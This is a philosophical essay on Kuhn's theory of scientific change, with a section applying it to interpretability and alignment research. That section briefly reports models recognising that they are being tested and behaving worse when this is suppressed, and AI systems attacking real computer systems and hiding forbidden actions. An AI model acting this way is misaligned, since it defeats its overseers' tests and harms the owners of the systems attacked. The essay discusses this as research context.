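In his answer, also in Lakatos and Musgrave, Kuhn reduced the dispute to one about research strategy. Popper agreed that scientists need a framework to work in, so they cannot be breaking out of one all the time, but the two still disagreed about whether scientists should always be trying to. Kuhn thought a field with a detailed and successful theory does better to exploit it, and to save criticism of the fundamentals for when normal research has exposed a serious fault. He thought Popper's strategy was the best available in philosophy, the arts and the less developed sciences.

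One of Kuhn's examples supports him less than he thought. He shared the physicist David Bohm's discontent with quantum theory but told the philosopher Paul Feyerabend that Bohm would almost certainly fail, because nobody would resolve the theory's paradoxes without connecting them to a technical puzzle in current physics. In 1964 John Bell, who had studied Bohm's alternative theory closely, derived an inequality that experimenters could test, which opened a large field of research. Kuhn was right that progress required a concrete problem, but Bell found it through the kind of criticism that Kuhn advised most physicists to leave alone.

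Rowbottom, in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, argues that Kuhn and Popper were both wrong to expect every scientist to do the same job at any given time. He argues that some members of a group can solve puzzles while others attack the theory. Kuhn came close to saying this. He thought it healthy that members of a group apply their shared values differently, because this spreads the group's risk. But he applied the point to crises and choices between theories, and said little about critics during normal science.

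### Normal science as severe testing

Mayo accepts Kuhn's view that normal science is what distinguishes science from other pursuits, but thinks he described it badly. Kuhn says that when a proposed solution to a puzzle fails, the community blames the scientist. According to Mayo, this can only mean that a hypothesis has failed a test. She therefore recasts normal science as the testing of local hypotheses, and adds a requirement that Kuhn only hinted at. Scientists may accept a hypothesis as the solution only if it has survived a severe test, meaning one it would very probably have failed if it were wrong.

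Suppose a chemist thinks that a sample contains a rare earth, and uses a test that comes out positive for 99 per cent of samples that contain it. If the test also comes out positive for 60 per cent of samples that do not, a positive result is weak evidence for the hypothesis. If it comes out positive for only 1 per cent of them, a positive result means that the hypothesis has passed a severe test.

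The same requirement explains why scientists should not blame a fundamental theory for every failure. The fault usually lies elsewhere, so a policy of blaming the theory would usually mislead them. The requirement also improves on Kuhn's explanation of why astrology was not a science. Kuhn observed that astrologers made predictions that failed and had reasonable excuses. Few people knew the exact moment of their birth, the tables of planetary positions were poor, and small errors could spoil a forecast. An astronomer whose prediction failed could check the data and the calculation, and perhaps adjust the theory. An astrologer had too many possible explanations and no way to choose between them, so could not learn from the failure. For Mayo, an inquiry is scientific if those who conduct it can learn from such tests, and she prefers to apply this standard to particular inquiries rather than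 whole fields.

Mayo then uses Kuhn's account of normal science to argue against his account of revolutions. Methods of testing come partly from statistics and the theory of instruments, so supporters of rival paradigms can share them, and a group that has used strict tests to establish an anomaly cannot honestly drop those tests when a rival paradigm explains it. This is persuasive as an account of how scientists ought to behave but weaker as a description of how they do, because a scientist who ignores a failure out of loyalty and one who has good grounds for suspecting the instruments may behave in the same way for years. Mayo says that Kuhn's picture of normal science is accurate for most important episodes, but her paper contains no survey to support this.

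### Before a paradigm

One of Kuhn's main examples of the pre-paradigm period, when rival schools still dispute a field's fundamentals, was electrical research in the early eighteenth century. Some investigators took attraction to be the basic effect and treated repulsion as a side effect, while others thought the two equally basic. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. Each school could explain some experiments well but had trouble with others. With no agreement to build on, each author had to start from first principles, with little guidance about which facts to collect.

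Attempts to bottle the supposed fluid led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin explained the jar by proposing that one of its surfaces gains as much of the fluid as the other loses. He had difficulty explaining why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but his theory was successful enough to draw most of the next generation of investigators into a single tradition. They could then take the basics for granted and study particular effects in detail.

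Kuhn admitted in his preface that this contrast was much too schematic, since each of the early schools has something much like its own paradigm. By 1970 he held that every scientific community has a paradigm in the broad sense, and that when a field matures it acquires one that makes normal puzzle-solving possible.

Kuhn also set four conditions to replace the simple test of whether a field has a paradigm. First, people in the field must be able to make concrete predictions about some range of natural phenomena. Second, for some interesting class of these phenomena, the predictions must succeed consistently. Third, a theory must justify the methods of prediction, explain why their success is limited and suggest how to improve them. Fourth, improving them must be hard enough to challenge very able people. Ptolemy's astronomy met all four conditions. Astrology failed the second because, apart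 from forecasts of such things as the tides, its practitioners could not say beforehand which predictions would come true. Kuhn used the term "proto-sciences" for fields that make testable predictions without meeting the other conditions, and he counted many of the social sciences of his day among them.

### Sociology

This classification mattered to sociologists in practice because it could imply that they should change how they worked. In *Thomas S. Kuhn as Sociologist of Knowledge*, the British sociologist John Urry (1973) described three ways sociologists used Kuhn, or could use him, to justify what they already wanted to do.

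The conservative use of Kuhn, which Urry called non-radical, was to argue that sociology must acquire a single paradigm and begin normal science. The obvious candidate combined quantitative methods with the view of society as a system whose parts serve functions. It had an exemplar in Émile Durkheim's *Suicide*, a study of differences in suicide rates. On the conservative view, sociologists should discourage philosophical controversy and do careful, limited studies.

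Some radicals regarded mainstream sociology as normal science and called for a revolution against it to establish a "critical" or "dialectical" sociology. Others drew on Kuhn's claim that a paradigm supplies its own standards. They argued that if sociology already contained many worldviews, with no common standard for comparing them, they could add another that would be no worse than the rest.

Urry thought that none of them had read Kuhn correctly. If sociology was still in its pre-paradigm period, Kuhn's account implied that several candidate paradigms would compete, and the conservatives had no evidence that it was time to choose one. The revolutionaries needed a period of normal science to rebel against, and Kuhn thought that a revolution comes only when scientists have nearly exhausted a paradigm's possibilities. Other sociologists wanted to add one more school, but Kuhn expected competition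 between schools to end with most of them eliminated.

Urry also complained that Kuhn never made it clear whether he was describing science or prescribing how to do it. Feyerabend had asked the same question in his essay for Lakatos and Musgrave's volume. Tsou, in *The Ambiguous Legacy of Kuhn's Structure for Normative Philosophy of Science*, quotes Kuhn's answer that he was doing both. Kuhn argued that the ways scientists behave serve certain functions, so scientists who want to improve knowledge should behave in roughly those ways unless something else would serve the same functions. But he restricted this advice to fields that already have a suitable theory. He said that social scientists who hoped to improve their field by first legislating agreement on fundamentals had badly misunderstood him, and that he had no recipe for turning a proto-science into a science.

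Urry's main objection was that Kuhn's account may not apply to sociology. Kuhn described small groups of specialists who write for one another and are fairly well insulated from the rest of society. Sociologists study the society they live in, and to claim the same insulation they would have to regard themselves as the only people whose work it does not affect. Urry also held that there are no universal laws of social life, and that explaining people's actions requires understanding what they mean by them. A sociologist who accepts this will find it hard to separate the subject from history, psychology and philosophy, and a revolution in sociology would redraw the boundaries between disciplines. This second argument will not persuade a sociologist who expects to find general laws. The point about insulation is harder to reject, because it does not depend on what sociologists think about laws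 or meaning.

Kuhn returned to the question in *The Natural and the Human Sciences*, a lecture he gave in 1989. The philosopher Charles Taylor had argued that the human sciences differ from the natural sciences because they have to interpret meanings. Kuhn replied that natural scientists also rely on concepts inherited from a particular culture, and that the Greeks grouped the objects in the sky differently from us. But he thought that natural scientists then use their concepts to solve puzzles, while people in the human sciences seem to go on reinterpreting. He knew of no principle that would prevent part of a human science from reaching normal science, and thought that parts of economics and psychology might already have done so. He doubted whether social and political systems stay the same for long enough for anyone to finish working out a theory of them, as the stars did while astronomers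 refined their tables.

### Interpretability and alignment research

Researchers in two young fields, interpretability and AI alignment, often call their own work "pre-paradigmatic". Interpretability researchers try to find out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Alignment researchers try to ensure that AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

Chris Olah and five colleagues made the connection with Kuhn explicit in *Zoom In* (2020). They proposed that the basic units of a neural network are features, such as a detector for curves, and that the connections between features form circuits that can be studied in detail. In a network that classifies pictures, they found a car detector that responds to windows above and wheels below. They also guessed that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They used Kuhn to describe their field as one in which researchers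 had not agreed on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge a result. Some researchers wanted a numerical score for interpretability methods, as in machine learning, while others wanted to test the methods on users. Olah and his colleagues suggested a standard from natural science, that someone who claims to understand a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when a researcher alters its connections. This resembles Mayo's local testing, and the circuits were candidates for exemplars.

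Many of the researchers doing this work hoped for a complete account of what goes on inside a model. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compared the goal to an MRI precise enough to reveal a model's inner workings in full, and thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. By the end of that year some leading researchers had changed their approach. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety and on which they can measure progress.

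In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited some of Anthropic's work on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. The model often recognised that researchers were testing it, which made its good behaviour in the tests hard to interpret. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model sometimes behaved worse. They answered a specific question without a full account of how the model works.

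Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives priority to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text may miss more. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

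This change was not a scientific revolution, because no rival theory of neural networks replaced the old one. It also doesn't look much like the start of normal science. Kuhn thought that scientists in a mature field can choose problems they have the tools to solve, whereas engineers and many doctors have to take on problems because they are urgent, and Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency.

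Particular groups do solve puzzles, however. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improvement to the Jacobian lens, a technique for identifying the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. The technique averages Jacobians, which are tables of how much each later quantity changes when an earlier one changes slightly, over many positions in a text, but some positions are very noisy and corrupt the average. The new version sorts the model's internal states into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In the team's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original or an earlier improvement, the R-lens. Much like normal scientists, the researchers had a familiar method, a known defect and a way to tell whether they had fixed it.

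The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, draws more theoretical puzzles from its Matching Sampling Principle, which Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, credits with producing many concrete technical problems. The principle is, roughly, that a method that works from a network's structure should estimate its behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computing. The group hopes to use such methods to estimate the risk of very rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random trials have about one chance in a thousand of finding a failure. Here too the researchers know what would count as a solution, but the standard is their own group's, and researchers elsewhere can ignore it without seeming incompetent.

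Researchers agree less about alignment as a whole. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), judged most current language models fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. He used a graph by Olah on which different groups place the difficulty of AI safety anywhere from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine and the Apollo programme in between. Present evidence does little to settle this dispute, because a model that behaves well in a test may be aligned or may have recognised the test. If a misaligned model would probably have passed too, the test was not severe in Mayo's sense.

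Whether the word "pre-paradigmatic" is useful depends on what people infer from it. *Zoom In* used it as a diagnosis, naming the missing agreement and proposing a standard to supply it. Kuhn's four conditions allow a more exact diagnosis. Interpretability researchers can make concrete predictions and have some repeatable successes, but they lack a general theory that explains why their methods succeed or fail. Alignment researchers have trouble with the predictions themselves, since many of the important ones concern systems that nobody has built yet.

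The word becomes an excuse when it suggests that the field will outgrow its disagreements. Kuhn did not say when that would happen, and sociologists were still waiting when Urry wrote. It is also doubtful that alignment researchers should wait for a paradigm at all. Kuhn treated medicine and engineering as fields that exist mainly to meet an outside need, and people in them can share reliable methods and learn from failures without agreeing on one fundamental theory. A better sign of progress would be rival groups starting to accept the same results as settled and use them in their own work.

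## Anomaly, crisis and revolution

Kuhn thought that the exact expectations of normal science help scientists to notice accidents as well as small errors in prediction. In November 1895 the German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with cathode rays (streams of electrons) when he noticed that a chemically coated screen, which should have stayed dark, was glowing at some distance from his shielded tube. He had discovered X-rays, which caused the glow, and over the next seven weeks he found that they travelled in straight lines, cast shadows and did not bend near a magnet.

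No accepted theory ruled out X-rays, yet Lord Kelvin, one of Britain's leading physicists, at first called them an elaborate hoax. Kuhn thought X-rays were a shock because laboratories all over Europe had cathode ray tubes. Other physicists must have been producing X-rays without knowing it, and would have to repeat some finished work with lead shielding. An anomaly can therefore violate expectations about instruments as well as predictions from a theory.

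### From anomaly to crisis

Scientists who find an anomaly usually keep the paradigm. They check the apparatus, redo the calculation, adjust a minor assumption or put the problem aside. Newton's theory of sound, for example, gives a speed of about 280 metres per second in air at freezing point, but the measured speed is about 331. Nobody gave up Newton's mechanics over this. The discrepancy disappeared when research on heat, undertaken for other reasons, showed that a sound wave warms the air it compresses, which makes the air springier and the wave faster.

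Kuhn doubted that any general rule could pick out the anomalies that lead to a crisis, but he described some circumstances that make a crisis more likely. An anomaly may block ordinary work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a result that casts doubt on an instrument that much of a field relies on. An anomaly may also be practically urgent, as errors in Ptolemy's astronomy were for people who needed a better calendar, or it may call the paradigm's fundamentals into question.

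The problem of the ether concerned basic assumptions of physics. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in an invisible medium, the ether, and expected to detect the earth's motion through it. When they detected none, they supposed that moving bodies drag some of the ether along with them, which explained the results well enough. In the last two decades of the century, they gradually accepted James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which was very hard to reconcile with any such drag. Observations that had posed no problem for decades then became anomalous, although nobody had found an error in them.

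In a crisis, more of the field's best people work on the problem, and each adjusts the paradigm a little differently. Eventually there are so many versions that specialists no longer agree about what the paradigm is, and some begin to doubt solutions that everyone had accepted. Scientists try experiments just to see what will happen, and they turn to philosophy and thought experiments to uncover their own assumptions. In 1925 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that physics was so confused that he wished he had been "a movie comedian". Less than five months later, Werner Heisenberg's new mechanics had given him hope again.

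These symptoms matter to the theory because they let a historian identify a crisis without knowing how it ended. Without them, Kuhn could call any trouble before a revolution a crisis, and his claim that crises lead to revolutions would be empty. He accepted that a crisis can end in three ways: ordinary methods may solve the problem, scientists may leave it for a later generation, or a rival paradigm may appear.

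Kuhn thought that the inventor of a rival paradigm is usually young or new to the field, though he admitted that the evidence for this was impressionistic. He also wrote that the new paradigm, or enough of a hint to develop later, comes to one person all at once. In Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, objected that if a rival takes years to develop, some people must be thinking outside the paradigm while it still dominates. His example was Newton's inverse-square law, which the historian Pierre Duhem had traced back through Hooke, Kepler and Copernicus. Kuhn's phrase "or enough of a hint" allows for theories that are incomplete when they first occur to someone, but it doesn't answer Watkins's point about the years of development.

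Once a rival exists, the field divides, and scientists transfer their allegiance one by one. Kuhn compared this with a political revolution, in which the parties recognise no common institution that could settle their dispute. Supporters of each paradigm argue partly from its own standards, so logic and experiment alone cannot compel anyone to change sides. (What else may persuade them is a separate question, about the criteria of choice.)

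### Why a paradigm needs a successor

Kuhn held that scientists never drop a paradigm until they have another to replace it, partly because he knew of no historical exception. He also argued that no paradigm solves all its problems. Every puzzle in normal science is a place where theory and nature do not yet match, and someone who distrusts the theory can see it as a counterexample. If counterexamples were enough to reject a theory, scientists would have to reject every theory all the time. So when they do reject one, they must have compared it with a rival as well as with nature.

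Researchers use a paradigm to decide which questions to ask and which measurements matter, so those who abandon it without a replacement have no way to continue. In Kuhn's view, they have left science, and their colleagues will fault them rather than the paradigm.

This last step is partly a matter of definition, as Kuhn more or less acknowledged when he said the claim would come to look like a tautology to anyone who accepted his theory. It also conflates believing a theory with using it. Einstein recalled feeling as if the ground had been pulled out from under him before he had any substitute for classical physics. He had evidently stopped believing in its foundations, but he and his colleagues went on using it. Kuhn's claim is much more plausible as a claim about which theories communities use than about which theories their members believe.

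### The trick playing cards

Kuhn's favourite illustration of how people respond to anomalies came from psychology. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades. The experimenters showed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, three times for 30, and so on up to one second, and stopped when the student had identified it correctly twice in a row.

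The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. By 350 milliseconds they had recognised every normal card, but after a second they had still failed to recognise about 10 per cent of the trick cards. All but one student at some point reported a trick card as an ordinary one, and one of them called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times. Half the students saw a compromise colour, such as purple or brown, on red spades or clubs. Sixteen became confused at some stage, and one exclaimed that he was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

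Students who had already recognised two or three trick cards identified the next one in less than a quarter of the time that others needed when a trick card came first. Practice with normal cards did not help, so the improvement probably came from a change in what the students expected.

Later work casts some doubt on Bruner and Postman's view that people resist seeing what they do not expect. Horner and Tung repeated the experiment in *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn* (2011) and concluded that their findings did not fit this view. FORRT's catalogue of replications classes the outcome as mixed in its entry *On the Perception of Incongruity*. *Strength of socio-political attitudes moderates electrophysiological responses to perceptual anomalies* describes another experiment, in which people's pupils widened when they looked at trick cards, even if they had not noticed anything odd. People may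 therefore register a mismatch before they can report it.

Even if the original result is sound, it concerns individuals. Kuhn conceded that such experiments are only suggestive and cannot show that a scientist's careful observation works in the same way. The experimenters knew what was on each card, whereas nobody can tell scientists what they are really looking at. The students also worked alone and saw each card for a second at most, while scientists can look again, build a better instrument and ask a colleague. A scientist who notices an anomaly can point it out to the rest of the community, and Kuhn's theory is largely about why that may not be enough to change their minds. The experiment therefore supports only his starting point, that expectation delays the recognition of an anomaly.

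### The chemical revolution

Kuhn's stages are easiest to follow in the replacement of phlogiston by oxygen. Early in the eighteenth century, the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl taught that all combustible materials contain phlogiston, a substance that escapes when they burn. On this theory, a metal consists of phlogiston and an earthy powder called its calx. Roasting the metal drives off the phlogiston and leaves the calx. Heating the calx with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, transfers phlogiston to the calx and turns it back into metal.

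Metals posed a problem for the phlogiston theory because they gain weight when they supposedly lose phlogiston. For example, 100 grams of mercury turn into about 108 grams of red calx. Chemists had known for centuries that some metals behave this way, but few had worried about it. Most things, like wood, get lighter when they burn, and chemists did not always regard weight as a measure of the quantity of matter, so a reaction that changed a body's colour and texture might change its weight too.

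Ordinary research gradually made this attitude harder to defend. As chemists used the balance more often and learned to collect the gases that reactions give off, they found more cases of weight gain. Newton's theory of gravity led them to conclude that more weight must mean more matter. Some of them proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, and others that particles of fire entered the metal as phlogiston left. Joseph Black had shown in 1756 that "fixed air", our carbon dioxide, differs from ordinary air, and his successors found so many other gases that they could not apply the phlogiston theory consistently. By the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as chemists working on gases.

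In 1772 Antoine Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the French Academy, recording his belief that burning substances absorb part of the atmosphere. He did not yet know which part. Two years later the English chemist Joseph Priestley collected a gas by heating the red calx of mercury and identified it as nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided that it was ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual, while Lavoisier described it as air itself, only purer.

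A standard test helped mislead both Priestley and Lavoisier. They mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide over water and measured what was left. Nitric oxide combines with oxygen to form a gas that dissolves in water, but two volumes of oxygen can take up four of nitric oxide, so one volume was too little to show how unusual the new gas was. Priestley later tried four volumes, partly by accident, and almost nothing was left.

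By 1777 Lavoisier had concluded that the gas was a distinct substance and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. In his best-known demonstration, he heated mercury for twelve days in a closed volume of air. Red calx formed on the metal, and about a sixth of the air disappeared. When he heated the calx more strongly, it turned back into mercury and gave off about as much gas as the air had lost. On his theory, a metal gains weight because it combines with oxygen, and the gain equals the weight of the oxygen. Most leading chemists accepted his theory during the next two decades, but Priestley defended phlogiston until he died in 1804.

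Kuhn used the history of oxygen to argue that its discovery did not happen at a single moment. Priestley produced the gas in 1774 but misidentified it. Lavoisier identified it better, but he believed until his death that oxygen contained the principle that makes substances acidic, an idea chemists kept until after 1810.

The order of events does not fit Kuhn's account well, however. He admitted that Lavoisier wrote his note less than a year after the first thorough study of weight gain, and before Priestley's publications had revealed the full extent of the crisis over gases. Lavoisier was responding to a difficulty that few others yet thought serious. The crisis may therefore be a better explanation of why chemists listened to him than of why he had the idea.

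### What chemistry lost

Lavoisier's chemistry could not answer some questions that the phlogiston theory had answered. Metals are shiny and easy to shape, and resemble one another much more than their ores do. Phlogiston chemists explained this by saying that every metal contains phlogiston and most ores lack it. They considered explaining the qualities of substances by principles such as phlogiston part of a chemist's job. After chemists gave up these principles, they could not explain why metals are alike, and for much of the nineteenth century they did not count this as a fault in a theory. Philosophers call such a loss of explanations in a revolution "Kuhn-loss".

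When chemists abandoned phlogiston theory, they lost its explanation of why metals resemble one another. Although the explanation was false, the loss mattered because chemists also stopped expecting an answer to a reasonable question. In the twentieth century, quantum mechanics answered it by attributing the shine and conductivity of metals to electrons that move freely through them. This history counts against the view that science is cumulative.

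According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Kuhn thought that a new theory must keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems, and that Kuhn-loss occurs mainly in qualitative explanation. The chemical case fits this well, since phlogiston explained why metals are similar but gave chemists no way to calculate how much weight a metal would gain.

### Uranus and Mercury

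Kuhn used the discovery of Uranus as a closer historical parallel to the trick cards. Between 1690 and 1781 astronomers recorded a star at least seventeen times in places where Uranus must have been. One of them saw it on four successive nights in 1769 without noticing that it moved. William Herschel, who had a better telescope, saw a disc in 1781 and announced that he had found a comet. Astronomers recognised it as a planet only months later.

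The old sightings then became useful data on the planet's orbit. But when Alexis Bouvard prepared tables of its motion in 1821, he could not fit the old and new observations to one orbit, so he discarded the old ones. Uranus soon strayed from the new tables as well, and by the mid-1840s it was about two minutes of arc from its predicted place, roughly a fifteenth of the moon's apparent width. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each kept Newton's laws and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had given him.

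Le Verrier tried the same approach on Mercury. In 1859 he reported that its orbit turned slightly faster than the known planets could explain, and suggested that one or more small bodies were circling closer to the sun. Astronomers searched for such a planet, which they named Vulcan, and several thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to about 2.00000016. This change would have accounted for Mercury's orbit, but better calculations of the moon's motion later ruled it out.

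Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with his general theory of relativity. In this theory, a planet's orbit turns by an extra 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)) radians per orbit, where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit's long axis and e a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this is about five ten-millionths of a radian, which adds up to the missing 43 seconds of arc over the roughly 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century.

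The cases of Uranus and Mercury looked alike at the start. In each, either Newton's law or the list of bodies in the solar system was wrong, and the misfit did not show which. Le Verrier was as reasonable in 1859 as he had been in 1846. This supports Kuhn's rejection of the idea that one firm counterexample should bring down a theory, since a rule requiring astronomers to abandon Newton's law because of Mercury would have required them to abandon it earlier because of Uranus.

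Mercury's orbit also shows that an anomaly may not cause a crisis even when every attempt to fit it into the paradigm fails. Kuhn said that this anomaly played no part in creating the crisis that led to relativity, and that astronomers had apparently not thought it fundamental enough. That may be true, but it explains little unless one can say in advance which anomalies scientists will think fundamental.

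### Toulmin's objection

Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher, denied that science alternates between two kinds of change. In 1961 he and the historian June Goodfield wrote that thoroughgoing revolutions in science are "just about out of the question" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*). Toulmin (1970) argued in *Does the Distinction between Normal and Revolutionary Science Hold Water?* that scientists revise their concepts all the time, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot. Historians had learned that even the French and Russian revolutions left much of the old administration in place. Many physicists who worked from 1890 to 1930 lived through the change from Newton to Einstein and could explain why they had changed their minds.

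Toulmin compared Kuhn with the geologists who believed in catastrophes. Georges Cuvier had inferred from sudden breaks in the layers of rock that a few vast upheavals, which no natural process could explain, had interrupted the earth's history. As Louis Agassiz studied more rocks, he had to assume more and smaller catastrophes, until there were so many that they formed regular patterns and geologists could look for natural causes. Toulmin thought that by 1965 Kuhn was likewise moving toward more and smaller revolutions. The blog post *More on Stephen Toulmin and Kuhn* (2018) quotes Toulmin's complaint that by admitting "micro-revolutions" Kuhn had "quietly abandoned the central distinction" of his theory.

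Kuhn wrote in his postscript that a revolution reconstructs the commitments of a group, which may have fewer than twenty-five members. He did not regard including such small revolutions as a retreat. Outsiders may not notice a revolution. Astronomers could treat X-rays as a simple addition to knowledge, whereas those who worked with cathode rays had to change their practice. If Kuhn is right, historians should expect to find many revolutions, most of them obscure.

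The geological comparison also helps Kuhn more than Toulmin intended. Earthquakes and the slow settling of mud both have natural causes, and earthquakes come in every size, but the two are still different processes. Kuhn can similarly accept that revolutions vary in size and that scientists have reasons for joining them, as long as revolutions involve a different process from normal science.

Kuhn then needs a way to tell a small revolution from a large piece of normal research. In the postscript, he suggests that in every revolution scientists may give up some generalisation they had treated as true partly by definition, as physicists did when Einstein made simultaneity relative. But this test seems to exclude the discovery of X-rays, which Kuhn counted as a small revolution. Physicists had expected their equipment not to emit unknown rays, and had not made this true by definition. Without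 a test, almost any surprising result could count as a revolution for somebody, and it would mean little to say that science advances through revolutions.

### The structure of DNA

The discovery of the structure of DNA raises a different difficulty, because it transformed biology without a preceding crisis. In the early 1950s geneticists could map genes on chromosomes but did not know how a gene copies itself. Many had expected genes to consist of protein, although in 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues had shown that DNA could carry a heritable trait from one strain of bacteria to another. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick, drawing on X-ray evidence from Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins, worked out that the molecule is a double helix. Each of the four bases pairs with a particular base on the opposite strand, so either strand determines the other, which suggested how genes are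 copied. Within about thirteen years biologists had deciphered the genetic code. Few in 1952 thought genetics was breaking down, and its laws of inheritance and chromosome maps survived the discovery.

Kuhn could reply that the discovery of DNA's structure was not a revolution, since it did not replace an incompatible paradigm. Watson and Crick were looking for a structure and found it with methods that other chemists had already used on large molecules, so they were solving a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. This reply fits the facts well, but it means that normal science can transform a whole discipline and that some of the greatest changes in science are not revolutions. In 1962 Kuhn had written that science hardly ever acquires unanticipated novelties cumulatively. He could say that the structure was anticipated because people were looking for it, but nobody had anticipated that it would suggest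 how genes are copied.

He could also call it a small revolution among the biologists who had expected genes to be made of protein. They did have to change their minds, but most of them had not been in crisis, and their change of mind was not the main reason the discovery mattered.

In 1962 Kuhn assumed that crises are a necessary condition for new theories. In the postscript to the 1970 edition, he called them only the usual prelude to a revolution and said that nothing important in his argument depended on their being necessary. He added that a crisis can begin outside the community that experiences it, for instance when another specialty develops an instrument such as the electron microscope.

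This concession is a bigger problem for Kuhn's theory than he admitted. He relied on crises to explain why scientists with good reason to keep their paradigm ever take a rival seriously. If some revolutions happen without a crisis, something else must have weakened their commitment, and Kuhn said very little about what. He also claimed that crises usually come first, but he had not counted how often they do, and his examples cannot settle the matter because he chose them to illustrate the pattern.

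## Incommensurability, or why rival paradigms are hard to compare

Supporters of rival paradigms often fail to convince one another, and Kuhn thought this was partly because their theories have no common measure. He called such theories incommensurable. The word comes from mathematics, and Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, his colleague at Berkeley, both applied it to scientific theories in 1962.

In geometry, two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits into each of them a whole number of times. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable. To see why, suppose a unit fits m times into the side and n times into the diagonal, and choose the largest such unit, so that m and n have no common factor. By Pythagoras's theorem, n² = 2m², so n is even, say n = 2k. Then m² = 2k², so m is also even. But m and n have no common factor, so no such unit exists. The two lengths are still easy to compare,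 since the diagonal is longer by a factor between 1.41 and 1.42, and one can narrow that range as far as one likes.

Many critics took Kuhn to mean that rival paradigms cannot be compared. Dudley Shapere, who reviewed *Structure* in 1964, later wrote that for Kuhn and Feyerabend the concepts of mass in Newton and Einstein are "too radically different to be compared at all" (Shapere 1998, *Incommensurability*). Kuhn rejected this reading. He claimed only that there is no neutral scale or language for comparing two paradigms point by point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three claims in his remarks, about standards, observation and meaning.

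### Standards

In the late seventeenth century, followers of René Descartes held that whirlpools of fine matter carry the planets round the sun. These vortices supplied a mechanism and explained why all the planets orbit in the same direction. Newton derived Kepler's laws from his law of gravity, but he had no mechanism for gravity and no physical reason for the common direction. The two sides could agree about all this and still disagree about which theory was better, because they disagreed about whether a theory of the planets must supply a mechanism, and each side's answer favoured its own theory.

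The two sides never disagreed completely, since both wanted a theory to fit the observations. Kuhn later listed five values that all scientists share. Shan's *Introduction* summarises Francesco Nappo's argument that new exemplars are comparable with old ones because they often grow out of analogies with them, as in James Clerk Maxwell's work on electromagnetism. Such analogies probably do make exemplars comparable, but they don't settle how heavily a missing mechanism should count against a theory.

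### Observation

Kuhn's main example of how paradigms affect observation was a stone swinging on a chain. An Aristotelian saw a stone falling with difficulty to its natural place because the chain held it back. Galileo saw a pendulum, a body that comes close to repeating the same motion forever. Kuhn thought this difference affected what each would measure. An Aristotelian would consider the stone's weight, the height from which it started and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo attended to the length of the pendulum, the angle of the swing and the time each swing took, which were the quantities he needed to find laws of the pendulum.

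Kuhn compared the change to a switch in how someone sees the duck-rabbit, a drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit. In *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of *Structure*, he wrote that what were ducks before a revolution "are rabbits afterwards". He also warned that the comparison can mislead. Someone looking at the drawing can switch back and forth and can point to the lines on the paper, which stay the same, but a scientist can't switch at will and has no separate view of nature to check against.

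This is the weakest of Kuhn's three claims. He was unsure whether the drawing was only an analogy, and he stretched the idea of seeing when he said that Lavoisier saw oxygen where Priestley had seen air without phlogiston, since both were looking at a colourless gas. Even with the pendulum, Galileo and an Aristotelian could have timed the stone with the same clock and agreed about where it was at each moment, though they differed about which measurements were worth making.

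### Meaning

In Newton's mechanics, mass is the quantity of matter in a body. It does not depend on the body's speed, and the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. In Einstein's physics, mass can turn into energy, according to E = mc². A helium nucleus has about 0.75 per cent less mass than its two protons and two neutrons have when separate, because energy escapes when they combine. A Newtonian would have to say that some matter has vanished, although all four particles are still there.

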